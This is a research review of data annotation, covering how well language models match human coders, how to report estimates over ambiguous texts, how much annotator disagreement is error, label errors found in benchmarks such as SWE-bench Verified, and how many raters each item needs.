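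A model can also match human labels without following the codebook. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He (2026) tested four open-source models on political events, where the annotator must identify what one actor did to another. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average F1 score from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of 312 examples. The models also did poorly when the codebook paired familiar label names with different definitions, which suggests that they relied partly on what the names usually mean. The order of the entries is not part of any definition, so its effect on the labels is a problem for the argument that anyone who applies the codebook is as good as anyone else.

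### Averages over ambiguous texts

Researchers often want labels in order to calculate something, such as the share of speeches that mention a threat. If some speeches have no settled label, the share has no single correct value either. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Its lower end counts every ambiguous text as "no", and its upper end counts every ambiguous text as "yes":

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\right]$$

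Here $\theta$ is the share of "yes" texts and $N$ is the number of texts. $\hat{Y}_i$ is the label a person or model gave text $i$, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $A_i$ is 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts.

Checking every text for ambiguity would use up the time that the models save. The researchers instead let disagreement among models flag the likely cases, giving a first guess $\hat{A}_i$, and correct the guess with a random sample that people review:

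$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi}\,(A_i - \hat{A}_i)$$

$S_i$ is 1 if people reviewed the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the chance that a text was chosen for review. The corrected value $\tilde{A}_i$ replaces $A_i$ in the formula for the range.

Suppose models label 1,000 texts and answer "yes" on 300, so the simple estimate is 30%. The models disagree on 150 texts, and so flag them as ambiguous; 70 of these have "yes" as the majority label. People then review a random 100 of the 1,000 texts, so each reviewed text represents ten. They find eight ambiguous texts that the models had not flagged, four of them labelled "yes", and three flagged texts that the codebook does settle, one of them labelled "yes".

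| | Labelled yes | Labelled no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by disagreement among models | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Ambiguous but not flagged (8 × 10) | +40 | +40 | +80 |
| Flagged but not ambiguous (3 × 10) | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Estimated ambiguous texts | 100 | 100 | 200 |

An estimated 100 of the 300 texts labelled "yes" are ambiguous, which leaves 200 clear ones. The share of "yes" texts is therefore between 20%, if none of the 200 ambiguous texts in the whole set count as "yes", and 40%, if all of them do.

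This version assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, though an extended version lets reviewers correct those too. If reviewers overlook ambiguous texts, the range is too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise them to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second defensible label.

They applied the method to a study of which states present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. Of 200 speech segments they reviewed, 24 were ambiguous. One called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not refer to the Security Council, whose authority over the issue is part of the study's definition. The study used regression to compare groups of states, and different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. When each segment had a single label, the same regression gave a far more precise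 estimate, but part of that precision came from labeling choices the definition does not justify.

Crowd truth would count an evenly split text as half a "yes". Nakamura and colleagues object that such an average measures something new, which depends on how much weight each reading gets. Their own range allows for every ambiguous text being resolved the same way. That is realistic when the texts share one source of ambiguity, because a single new rule would settle them all. The range can look too cautious when each text is ambiguous for a different reason, since a uniform resolution is then less realistic.

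### Two tasks where replacement looks less safe

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied how speakers in TED talks express opinions and feelings. Annotators decided whether a sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed an emotion, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. Twenty-four linguistics students practised for a semester and labelled 22 talks, with two students per talk. A senior researcher labelled 440 sentences to serve as the gold standard. The table gives alpha for each decision.

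| | Evaluative or not | Emotion | Behaviour | Thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Three models, each with the senior researcher | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models' labels were closer to the senior researcher's than the students' were on all three types of evaluation, so the models passed the test of matching ordinary annotators. But Imamovic and colleagues consider both sets of labels too unreliable for training a classifier. The models also had a consistent bias. They labelled many judgements of behaviour as emotion and found only 16–22% of the sentences that the senior researcher had marked as judging behaviour.

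Part of the problem was that the codebook did not specify whether to label a sentence's literal meaning or what it implies. For example, "I think it's been a weird 100 years" can be read as an assessment of the century or as criticism of the people who lived in it. None of the students were native English speakers, and one person's labels are a weak gold standard for such a subjective task. The study shows that a model can label as well as the available people even when neither labels well enough.

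The results for Bangla are less favourable to the models. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 social media comments and asked 17 models to label each as one of five kinds of hateful content or as not hateful. The gold label was the majority vote of three graduate students. The researchers also told the models to answer as annotators with a particular identity, such as "female" or "journalist", to see whether the labels changed.

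When GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled as a journalist and as a non-journalist, the mismatch between its labels reached 31%. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, had a mismatch of only 0.86% between "female" and "not female". Most models gave explanations that closely resembled the students' reasons even when they chose the wrong label. A plausible explanation, like the one GPT-4 gave for the Down syndrome tweet, is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

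Hasan and colleagues rated none of the 17 models "human-like", but their standard was strict. To get the top score for classification, a model needed an F1 and a kappa of at least 85% against the students' majority vote. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on English hate speech, people with detailed guidelines reached a kappa of only 0.78 with one another. The models were also old for a 2026 study, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1 and Gemini 2.0. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best current models, but a team working in Bangla still can't rely on evidence from English political texts and would need to test models on its own texts.

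### When a model departs from the human label

Most evaluations, including the one by Gilardi and colleagues, count a model as wrong when its label differs from the human one. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the person may be wrong instead, or that the text and codebook may allow both labels. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of language models in political science, similarly argues that human gold standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. The argument extends Aroyo and Welty's criticism of the gold label, which concerned disagreement among people.

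It also weakens the case for the models, because if a model can differ from human labels without being wrong, agreement with them does not prove it right. Nakamura and colleagues nevertheless rely mainly on agreement with people as evidence of quality. They reply that researchers can rarely observe the truth about a concept such as climate security and must build up indirect evidence. That is reasonable, but it makes the few tests that check labels against an independently known answer, such as Törnberg's, especially valuable.

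The argument also applies only to prescriptive labels, in Röttger and colleagues' sense. In a descriptive project, researchers want to measure people's own answers, so a model whose labels differ from those answers has failed to predict them.

The practical gains are large for researchers who can rely on the models. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, expect the models to let scholars anywhere carry out sophisticated analyses without massive resources. Törnberg argues that they also make it easier to compare countries, which used to require separate annotators or training data for each language.

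Training a chatbot can involve both prescriptive and descriptive labels. Törnberg describes people ranking draft answers to help train ChatGPT. A developer can instead ask a language model to choose the better of two answers, usually according to written principles, and train an assistant on those choices. This makes it cheap to collect preference labels in very large numbers. If the principles prohibit citing invented sources, the model's choice can be right or wrong, and the case for replacing people is much the same as for any other codebook. But if the developer wants to know which tone users like, the model can only predict their preferences, and an assistant trained on its choices will follow them even where users would choose differently.

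## How much disagreement is error?

If every item has one true label, then when two annotators disagree, at least one has made a mistake, so all disagreement is error. Supporters of crowd truth accept that some annotators are careless, but they expect many disagreements to remain after a project discounts careless answers. Much of the research on these remaining disagreements concerns natural language inference, the task behind the parachute and headphones items, in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a context.

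As the parachute item showed, "follows" can mean that a statement is strictly implied by logic or that ordinary readers would infer it. Language researchers have mostly used the second sense, following a 2006 definition that asks only whether a typical reader would infer that the statement is "most likely true". *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) explains that the field never formally agreed how precise the task should be, and that widely used datasets favour natural judgements over strict guidelines.

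### Adding annotators to see whether a split persists

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 crowd workers to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

They assumed that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would form a bell curve around one value, the true label. A difficult pair might have a wider curve, but still only one peak. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that allowed several. If the second model predicted the ten unseen ratings better, the extra peaks were probably not due to chance in who had answered.

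About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second peak. In one of them, people disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily involves force. Most pairs had only one peak, which the researchers take as consensus around one label. They do not report what share of the ratings were errors, and their method could not measure it, because a single wide peak can contain both errors and mild differences of opinion.

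Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree about isolated sentences because they fill in the missing context differently, and found that disagreement rose when workers saw more context. Workers rated pairs of related words shown alone, in sentences, or in full paragraphs. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort, so some of the increase may come from carelessness. But the advantage of the model with several peaks was about twice as large for sentences and paragraphs as for single words, and random slips should widen a peak rather than create a second one.

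Nie and colleagues tested persistence more directly. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three earlier datasets. They recruited a separate crowd to label 200 items from each dataset another 100 times. The two crowds' label distributions were very similar, with average distances between 0.04 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For the datasets where Nie and colleagues had chosen only items with a 3–2 split, the table shows how often the second crowd's most common label matched two earlier majorities.

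| | Match with the original five votes | Match with the first 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78% | 94% |
| MNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts | 66% | 86% |

The quality checks in ChaosNLI give a rough estimate of how often workers make careless mistakes. Workers who had passed the entry test still got about 8% of the easy check items wrong. At that rate, careless mistakes alone would produce about eight dissenting votes in 100, enough to explain the seven on the headphones item. People may make such mistakes more often on difficult items, but they would have to make them about six times as often to produce the 50 dissenting votes on the parachute item.

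An even split could still arise if nearly everyone was undecided, because the instructions told annotators to choose a category even when they felt uncertain. The slider experiment is better evidence, because undecided people would probably leave the slider near the middle, and their ratings would form one peak instead of two.

A split that persists can still come from error. If a sentence misleads 30% of readers, it will mislead about 30 of the next 100. More votes give a better estimate of the minority's size, but they don't show whether the minority has a good reason for its answer.

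### Asking annotators for reasons and a second look

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 items drawn at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and explain each label in one sentence. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, and they could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

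In one item, the context is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose neutral because the context gives only a low price and no maximum, and all four later accepted their explanations. A third chose entailment with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four rejected, including its writer. The fourth chose contradiction because the context mentions cents, but later rejected that explanation, although two of the others accepted it.

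Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it to the item later rejected their own explanation. Entailment and contradiction are therefore both errors in this example. They also report results for a rule that keeps a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accept an explanation for it, which would keep contradiction.

| | Before review | After annotators reviewed their own labels | After colleagues reviewed them |
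|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct labels on the 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Share of labels rejected | | 14.7% | 26.9% |
| Average labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The share of labels rejected understates the share of disagreement that is error, because the 878 labels include many that nobody disputed. One label for each item would make 500, so the other 378 are second or third labels. Annotators rejected 129 of their own labels, equal to at most 34% of those extra labels, and their colleagues rejected 236, or at most 62%. These are upper limits because some of the rejected labels may have been the only one on their item. In preference data, where people choose between chatbot answers, Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that less than a quarter of disagreements are pure error.

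The VariErr figures apply to difficult items, since ChaosNLI includes only MNLI items on which the original five annotators had split 3–2. They also count two labels from the same person as disagreement, although that person may think both are defensible.

The choice of judge matters most for "neutral". Other annotators rejected 118 explanations for that label, but the people who wrote them still accepted 92 of those. These labels are errors if the other annotators have the final say, and a reading that only one person holds will usually count as a mistake. Letting annotators judge themselves means that a stubborn person's mistakes will count as variation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose self-review, which is the better rule for a project that wants to preserve minority readings. But annotators might reject a clumsy explanation for a sound label, or change their minds after reading explanations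 from three others who disagree.

The review also shows that vote counts identify errors poorly. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by their popularity in ChaosNLI, 35 of the 100 least popular were errors, compared with about 15 expected in a random selection. A project that deleted all 100 would therefore lose 65 labels that an annotator still defended. Ranking the labels by fellow annotators' approvals placed 47 errors among the 100 most suspect labels, and ranking them with GPT-4, which also read the explanations, placed 46. *EVADE* (2025) extends the approach to explanations that language models write and check themselves.

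### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to estimate where disagreement comes from. Their model adapts one that survey researchers use for answers that differ from the truth:

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_i + \beta_i + \rho_j + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$Y^*_{ijt}$ is annotator $j$'s tendency to label item $i$ correctly on occasion $t$, which the model converts into a probability. The true label is $\mu_i$, and the other three terms are sources of error. They illustrate each with a claim that annotators have to check:

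- Item difficulty, $\beta_i$, affects everyone. Two annotators both mark "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as unverifiable when the correct label is false.
- A stable annotator tendency, $\rho_j$, follows one person from item to item. An annotator without medical knowledge repeatedly rejects a true claim about vitamin D.
- Momentary noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$, comes from tiredness or distraction. Someone labels "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" correctly on one occasion and incorrectly on another.

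This version assumes one truth per item, as Dawid and Skene's model does. To allow individual truths, Chew and colleagues replace $\mu_i$ with

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_i + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is a lasting difference in how annotator $j$ understands item $i$. For example, two people might consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each might give the same answer every time.

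Separating a lasting difference from momentary noise requires the same person to label the same item more than once, and the VariErr annotators did not relabel anything. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label by two rules and treated the two scores as if they came from two occasions. The first rule counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. The second counted such a label as correct if its explanation did not make sense. Chew and colleagues attribute the variation between occasions to momentary noise, but it comes from the scoring rules, since the annotator answered only once.

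Their test of individual truths does not depend on those scores. It models the chance that a judge approved an explanation in the second round:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{1-P(\text{approve})} = \alpha + u_{\text{item}} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{labeler}} + u_{\text{pair}}$$

The labeler is the annotator who gave the label and wrote the explanation. The pair term is high when a particular judge approves a particular labeler's explanations more often than the other terms predict. The table shows how much each term varied. The approval rate is about 90% when the item, judge, labeler and pair are all average, and the last column shows the rate when one of them is one standard deviation less favourable.

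| Source | Variance | Approval rate when this source is less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 78% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% |
| Labeler | 0.02 | 89% |
| Pair of labeler and judge | 0.23 | 86% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared truth. Their own criterion for individual truths requires the variances for labelers and pairs to be much larger than the variance for items, but they are much smaller (0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94). Their explanation of the criterion also mentions high variance among judges, which the data do show, although at 1.16 it is only slightly above the variance for items. The data also fail the criterion for a shared truth, which requires items to vary much more than anything else, so they fit a mixture of the two.

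The high variance among judges is also weak evidence that they had different truths. It shows that some judges approved more explanations than others, regardless of the item or who wrote the explanation. Two teachers can agree completely on which essays are better even if one fails twice as many students. The same problem affects the finding that annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own labels, while the rate hardly varied between items, because some annotators may have been harder on themselves than others.

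The pair term is closer to what individual truths would produce, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the total variance in the table. It also includes people judging their own work, because four labelers and four judges make 16 pairs only if each annotator is also paired with themselves. If annotators tended to approve their own explanations, that would count as alignment between labeler and judge. Chew and colleagues add that two people may align because they had the same training or use the same shortcut, so they treat the result as evidence for individual truths, not proof.

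Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much annotators vary. Even if the researchers knew exactly how strict each judge was, a standard 95% interval for the variance in strictness among judges in general would run from less than half the estimate to more than ten times it. The better evidence for variation in VariErr is that at least 249 second or third labels remained after annotators reconsidered their own answers, and at least 142 remained even when colleagues had the final say.

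### Gold labels that were plainly wrong

Audits of published datasets provide the best evidence for the other side. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller argued that wrong labels were common enough to make comparisons between models unreliable. Researchers have since looked for such errors in newer data. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues consider label errors together with uncertainty among annotators.

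A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used to compare their models. A model receives a description of a software problem and has to change the code to fix it. The fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests, which therefore serve as the gold label. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before it entered the set.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). This rate is high partly because OpenAI chose tasks that had given a model trouble. If every other task in the benchmark were sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%.

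In 49 of them, the tests enforced details that the description didn't require. One test needed a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a working fix failed if it used another name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description omitted. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a code change that had repaired three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

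A test that rejects a working fix is wrong from any perspective. These cases support the claim that gold labels can contain plain errors, and they show that agreement doesn't rule errors out, since three experts had reviewed and passed every task. But the most common flaw, treating one acceptable solution as the only correct one, also supports Aroyo and Welty's first criticism. A better test would accept every working fix, which abandons the idea of a single right answer but still distinguishes right from wrong.

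The errors also affected models unequally. If all 82 flawed tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. A co-creator of the benchmark, posting online as ofirpress, gave the top score as 93.9%, which would require passing about 50 of the flawed tasks. One explanation is that models had seen the official solutions during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of these tasks, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled the option from the software's release history in its written reasoning. The flawed tests could therefore reward a model for remembering an answer and penalise one that worked out a different, equally good solution.

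OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged some of the 731 public tasks, and two reviews then checked the flagged tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Another audit, *SWE-bench Pro Is Even Worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

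What the auditors counted may explain much of the difference between these estimates. OpenAI included tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, which are broken but not unsolvable. Excluding tasks where this was the main problem lowers its figures to about 23% for the agents and 25% for the engineers, close to the top of the other audit's range. Auditors are annotators too, and their error counts depend on their own codebook. The engineers and the agents did not always agree about what was wrong with a task, but "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task.

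## How many annotators an item needs, and which ones

OpenAI could pay five engineers to check each suspect programming task. Most projects have less to spend, so they must choose between labeling more items and collecting more labels per item, and between a few experts and a larger crowd. Two of the seven myths in the 2015 essay are that one annotator per item is enough and that experts give better labels than lay people.

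### What fifteen annotators can measure

Aroyo and Welty found medical sentences with five or six popular readings, more than any one annotator could supply. To see how many workers a sentence needs, they had 10, 20 and 30 workers label the same 30 sentences and counted how often the workers chose each of 16 relations. The proportions looked the same with 20 workers as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments with up to 50 workers, the proportions stopped changing at 15. Aroyo and Welty thought the number needed probably varied with the subject, but did not investigate this closely. Dumitrache and colleagues later wrote that each task has its own optimal number.

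The essay's chart adds up the votes on all 30 sentences. With ten workers per sentence, that is at least 300 votes, so the totals can be steady even when the pattern of votes on any single sentence still depends heavily on which workers labeled it.

Basic statistics shows how heavily. Suppose a share $p$ of all potential annotators would give an item a certain label, and a project asks $n$ of them at random. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the share observed and the true share, is

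$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Annotators | Standard error, true share 50% | Standard error, true share 20% | Chance that nobody gives a label with a 20% share | Chance that nobody gives a label with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 23 points | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 22 points | 18 points | 33% | 59% |
| 15 | 13 points | 10 points | 4% | 21% |
| 100 | 5 points | 4 points | almost 0 | almost 0 |

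Fifteen annotators are enough to discover that a fifth of readers see a sentence differently, but too few to measure the size of a minority accurately. An item that divides people evenly will produce a split of 10–5 or wider about 30% of the time. Halving the error would take four times as many annotators, or 60.

The essay's claim that one annotator is too few holds for any project that wants to know how people read an item. Even three or five annotators often include no one who shares a sizeable minority's reading. But many projects only want a model that gives good answers and may not need to know the split on each item.

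### Relabelling old items or labelling new ones

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, asked when a project should pay for a second label on an old item instead of a first label on a new one. They took 12 datasets with known yes-or-no labels and flipped each label with a fixed probability to imitate careless annotators. They trained decision trees, simple models that sort items through a series of tests, on the resulting data and scored them against the correct labels.

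Whether it was better to relabel old items or label new ones depended on how accurate the annotators were and how many items the project already had. On a mushroom dataset, when annotators were right 60% of the time and the project had 100 items, extra labels for the old items helped more than new items did. When annotators were right 80% of the time and the project had 50 items, new items helped more, because once repeated votes had corrected nearly all of the 50 labels, further votes could fix little.

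The cost of obtaining an item also affects how many labels it should get. Someone may have to take a photograph or extract a product description before anyone can label it. If this costs 3 units and a label costs 1, an item with five labels costs 8 units, only twice as much as an item with one. At these costs, with annotators who were right 60% of the time, a majority vote over five labels beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

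Sheng and colleagues got better results by choosing which items to relabel. For each item, they estimated the chance that the majority would change if they could ask everyone. If they assume nothing beforehand about the share of yes votes, that chance is 0.06 after a 3–0 vote, 0.34 after 3–2, and 0.02 after 60–40. They combined this score with a measure of how uncertain the trained model's prediction was for the item. Picking the items with the most evenly divided votes works badly. With annotators this poor, a 600–400 vote looks divided but leaves little doubt about the true label, while three matching votes may all be wrong.

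| How the project chose items to relabel | Average accuracy over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| All items in turn | 73.7% |
| Uncertain votes | 76.4% |
| Uncertain model | 78.8% |
| Both | 79.5% |

The combined rule beat relabelling in turn on every dataset, but Sheng and colleagues assumed that each item has one true label and that all items are equally hard. On real text, a project using the voting score would keep paying for more labels on items like the parachute sentence, because an even split scores 0.5 however many people have voted. More votes can't settle such an item. The project would also stop collecting labels for a 60–40 item, which counts as solved under this rule even though two in five people disagree with the majority.

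Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make the best case for one label per item. The usual objection is that a project can't spot bad annotators unless their work overlaps. With one label per item, Dawid and Skene's method rates every worker as perfect, because nobody contradicts anyone. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on the raw labels and compare its predictions with each worker's labels. They use the differences to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, then retrain the model, relying less on workers who often disagreed with it. This works only if each worker labels many items and the model learns the general pattern without memorising the mistakes.

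They also derive a limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one available. For a fixed total number of labels, two equally common categories and equally good workers, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1-2\beta}$$

$r$ is the number of labels per item. The numerator grows with $r$ because more labels per item means fewer items. $\beta$ is the average probability that the method assigns to the wrong label after seeing all $r$ answers. With one worker who is right 70% of the time, that probability is 0.3 when the worker is right and 0.7 when the worker is wrong, so $\beta$ is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The table gives the formula's value, where lower is better, when the project knows exactly how accurate its workers are.

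| Workers' accuracy | 1 label per item | 3 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Khetan and colleagues conclude that labelling each item once is the best strategy when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, which is about the accuracy at which one label and three labels do equally well. In their experiments, single labels also did best with much less accurate workers. Their method did best with one label per image in a test on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, where about a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, for an average accuracy of about 28%.

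However, the result depends on the method. When the researchers weighted the same labels with Dawid and Skene's estimates, the model improved as they went from one label per image to five, even though this left a fifth as many images. Single labels may therefore not work as well for a team that trains on plain majority votes.

The evidence from real annotators comes from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which crowd workers marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. With a total of 35,000 labels, labeling 35,000 images once each gave better results than labeling fewer images up to seven times each. Label quality still mattered, as the F1 scores with all nine available labels per image show. The new method reached 0.451, compared with 0.433 for majority vote and 0.512 for a model trained on the final, cleaned labels.

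The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Khetan and colleagues assume that unlabelled items are free, which holds for photographs on the internet but not for patient records that someone has to collect. Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling helped most when items were expensive and annotators were inaccurate. The belief that one annotator is enough is therefore often correct for training.

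### More items or more raters in a test set

Test sets need separate treatment because developers use them to decide which of two models is better. Projects commonly collect three to five labels per test item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to the 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, which was about training labels.

To find a better number, they simulated tests comparing two models, one known to be better. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of real labels and used it to generate items, each with its own label distribution. Simulated raters and model A drew their answers from that distribution. Model B drew from a version with 30% noise mixed in, so a good test should show that A is better. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then looked for the smallest total that gave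 a p-value of 0.05 or less. Such a p-value means that a difference at least this large would arise at most 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

The models were scored in several ways. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with people's most common answer. Total variation compares the whole distributions by adding up the differences in each label's share. If people split 60–40 and the model splits 50–50, the total variation is 0.2.

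| Source of the labels | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

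Accuracy favoured one or two raters in four of the five cases because taking the majority answer hides small differences between models. Suppose people split 70–30 on a comment, model A also splits 70–30, and model B splits 60–40. If each model answers a hundred times, both will have the same most common answer, so B will look as accurate as A. Total variation still measures the difference, and more raters make it clearer.

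In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise developers to add more items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority, and to use more raters per item if they care about the range of opinion. They add that three to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Welty also co-wrote the 2015 essay, but the new advice is more moderate because it accepts that one label per item can be the right design for some tests.

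A serious weakness of the advice to buy many raters is that it leaves too few items. For total variation, dividing the totals in the table by the number of raters gives about eight toxic comments, six chatbot conversations and, in the 12-label case, a single tweet. Six conversations are too few to test a chatbot's safety. Such small tests look adequate in the simulation because it draws every item from the same statistical distribution and damages model B in the same way throughout. A real chatbot may handle insults well and medical questions badly, and only a varied set of items would reveal that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not check the results against newly collected data.

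The gain from more raters can also be small. One example, based on the toxic comments, kept the total at 2,500 labels while changing the design.

| Design | Runs in which A beat B on accuracy | Runs in which A beat B on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 items, 1 rater each | 86% | 86% |
| 100 items, 25 raters each | 56% | 77% |
| 10 items, 250 raters each | 23% | 87% |

For accuracy, concentrating the labels on a few items made the test useless. For total variation, 250 raters per item were barely better than one. Pandita and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, which show how precisely a test measures the gap between models. For total variation on the five real datasets, the intervals were narrowest with one to eight raters per item, though the size of the gap also changes with the number of raters.

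Other studies disagree in the same way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that repeated studies were more likely to rank the systems in the same order when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), by the same team as *Forest vs Tree*, finds that as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible for the same money. The first study compared only one rating with two, so it can't rule out a benefit from many more ratings per item.

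### Counting people as well as labels

These simulations treat each label as if it came from a new person. In practice the same people label many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. If the same $K$ people rate the same $N$ items, the variance of the average rating is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ measures how much ratings vary for that reason. Adding items does nothing to the middle term. Suppose raters differ in how often they call a chatbot's answers unsafe, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average from five raters will typically be off by about 7 points, whether they rate 50 conversations or 50,000. With 100 raters, the error falls to 1.5 points.

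Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect with real ratings. DICES suits this because all 123 of its raters judged all 350 conversations. They repeatedly resampled the data in two ways, either picking ratings separately for each conversation or picking raters and keeping all of each rater's ratings together.

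Keeping each rater's ratings together made the tests less conclusive. For one distribution-based measure, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. When model B was only slightly worse than model A, 25,000 labels were enough to show a difference in accuracy if the researchers ignored who gave each rating, but even 50,000 were not enough if they didn't. In the dataset of toxic comments, where all 20 comments in a batch had the same small group of raters, accounting for the groups raised the number of labels needed for the accuracy comparison from 500 to 2,500.

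This study also weakens the rule that accuracy calls for more items and few raters per item. One rater per item was still best for toxic comments, but the best number was 40 for DICES and 100 for the offensive texts, even when the researchers ignored who the raters were. This may be partly because DICES has only 350 conversations, so a large simulated test repeats them many times. Since the best design evidently varies with the data, a developer could run such a simulation on a pilot sample before buying the rest of the labels.

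The evidence supports a different design for each goal:

| Goal | Labels per item | People |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model to give one answer | One, if annotators are right more than about four times in five and new items are cheap; otherwise relabel the doubtful items | A smaller group whose members each label many items, so that the project can estimate their error rates |
| Find out which of two models is more accurate | Usually few, on as many varied items as possible | Many, so that one strict rater cannot decide the result |
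| Report how often a model is right | Enough to make each gold label dependable | People who can tell the right answer |
| Describe how opinion divides on an item | About 15 to notice a large minority, about 100 to measure it | A broad sample of the people whose opinion matters |

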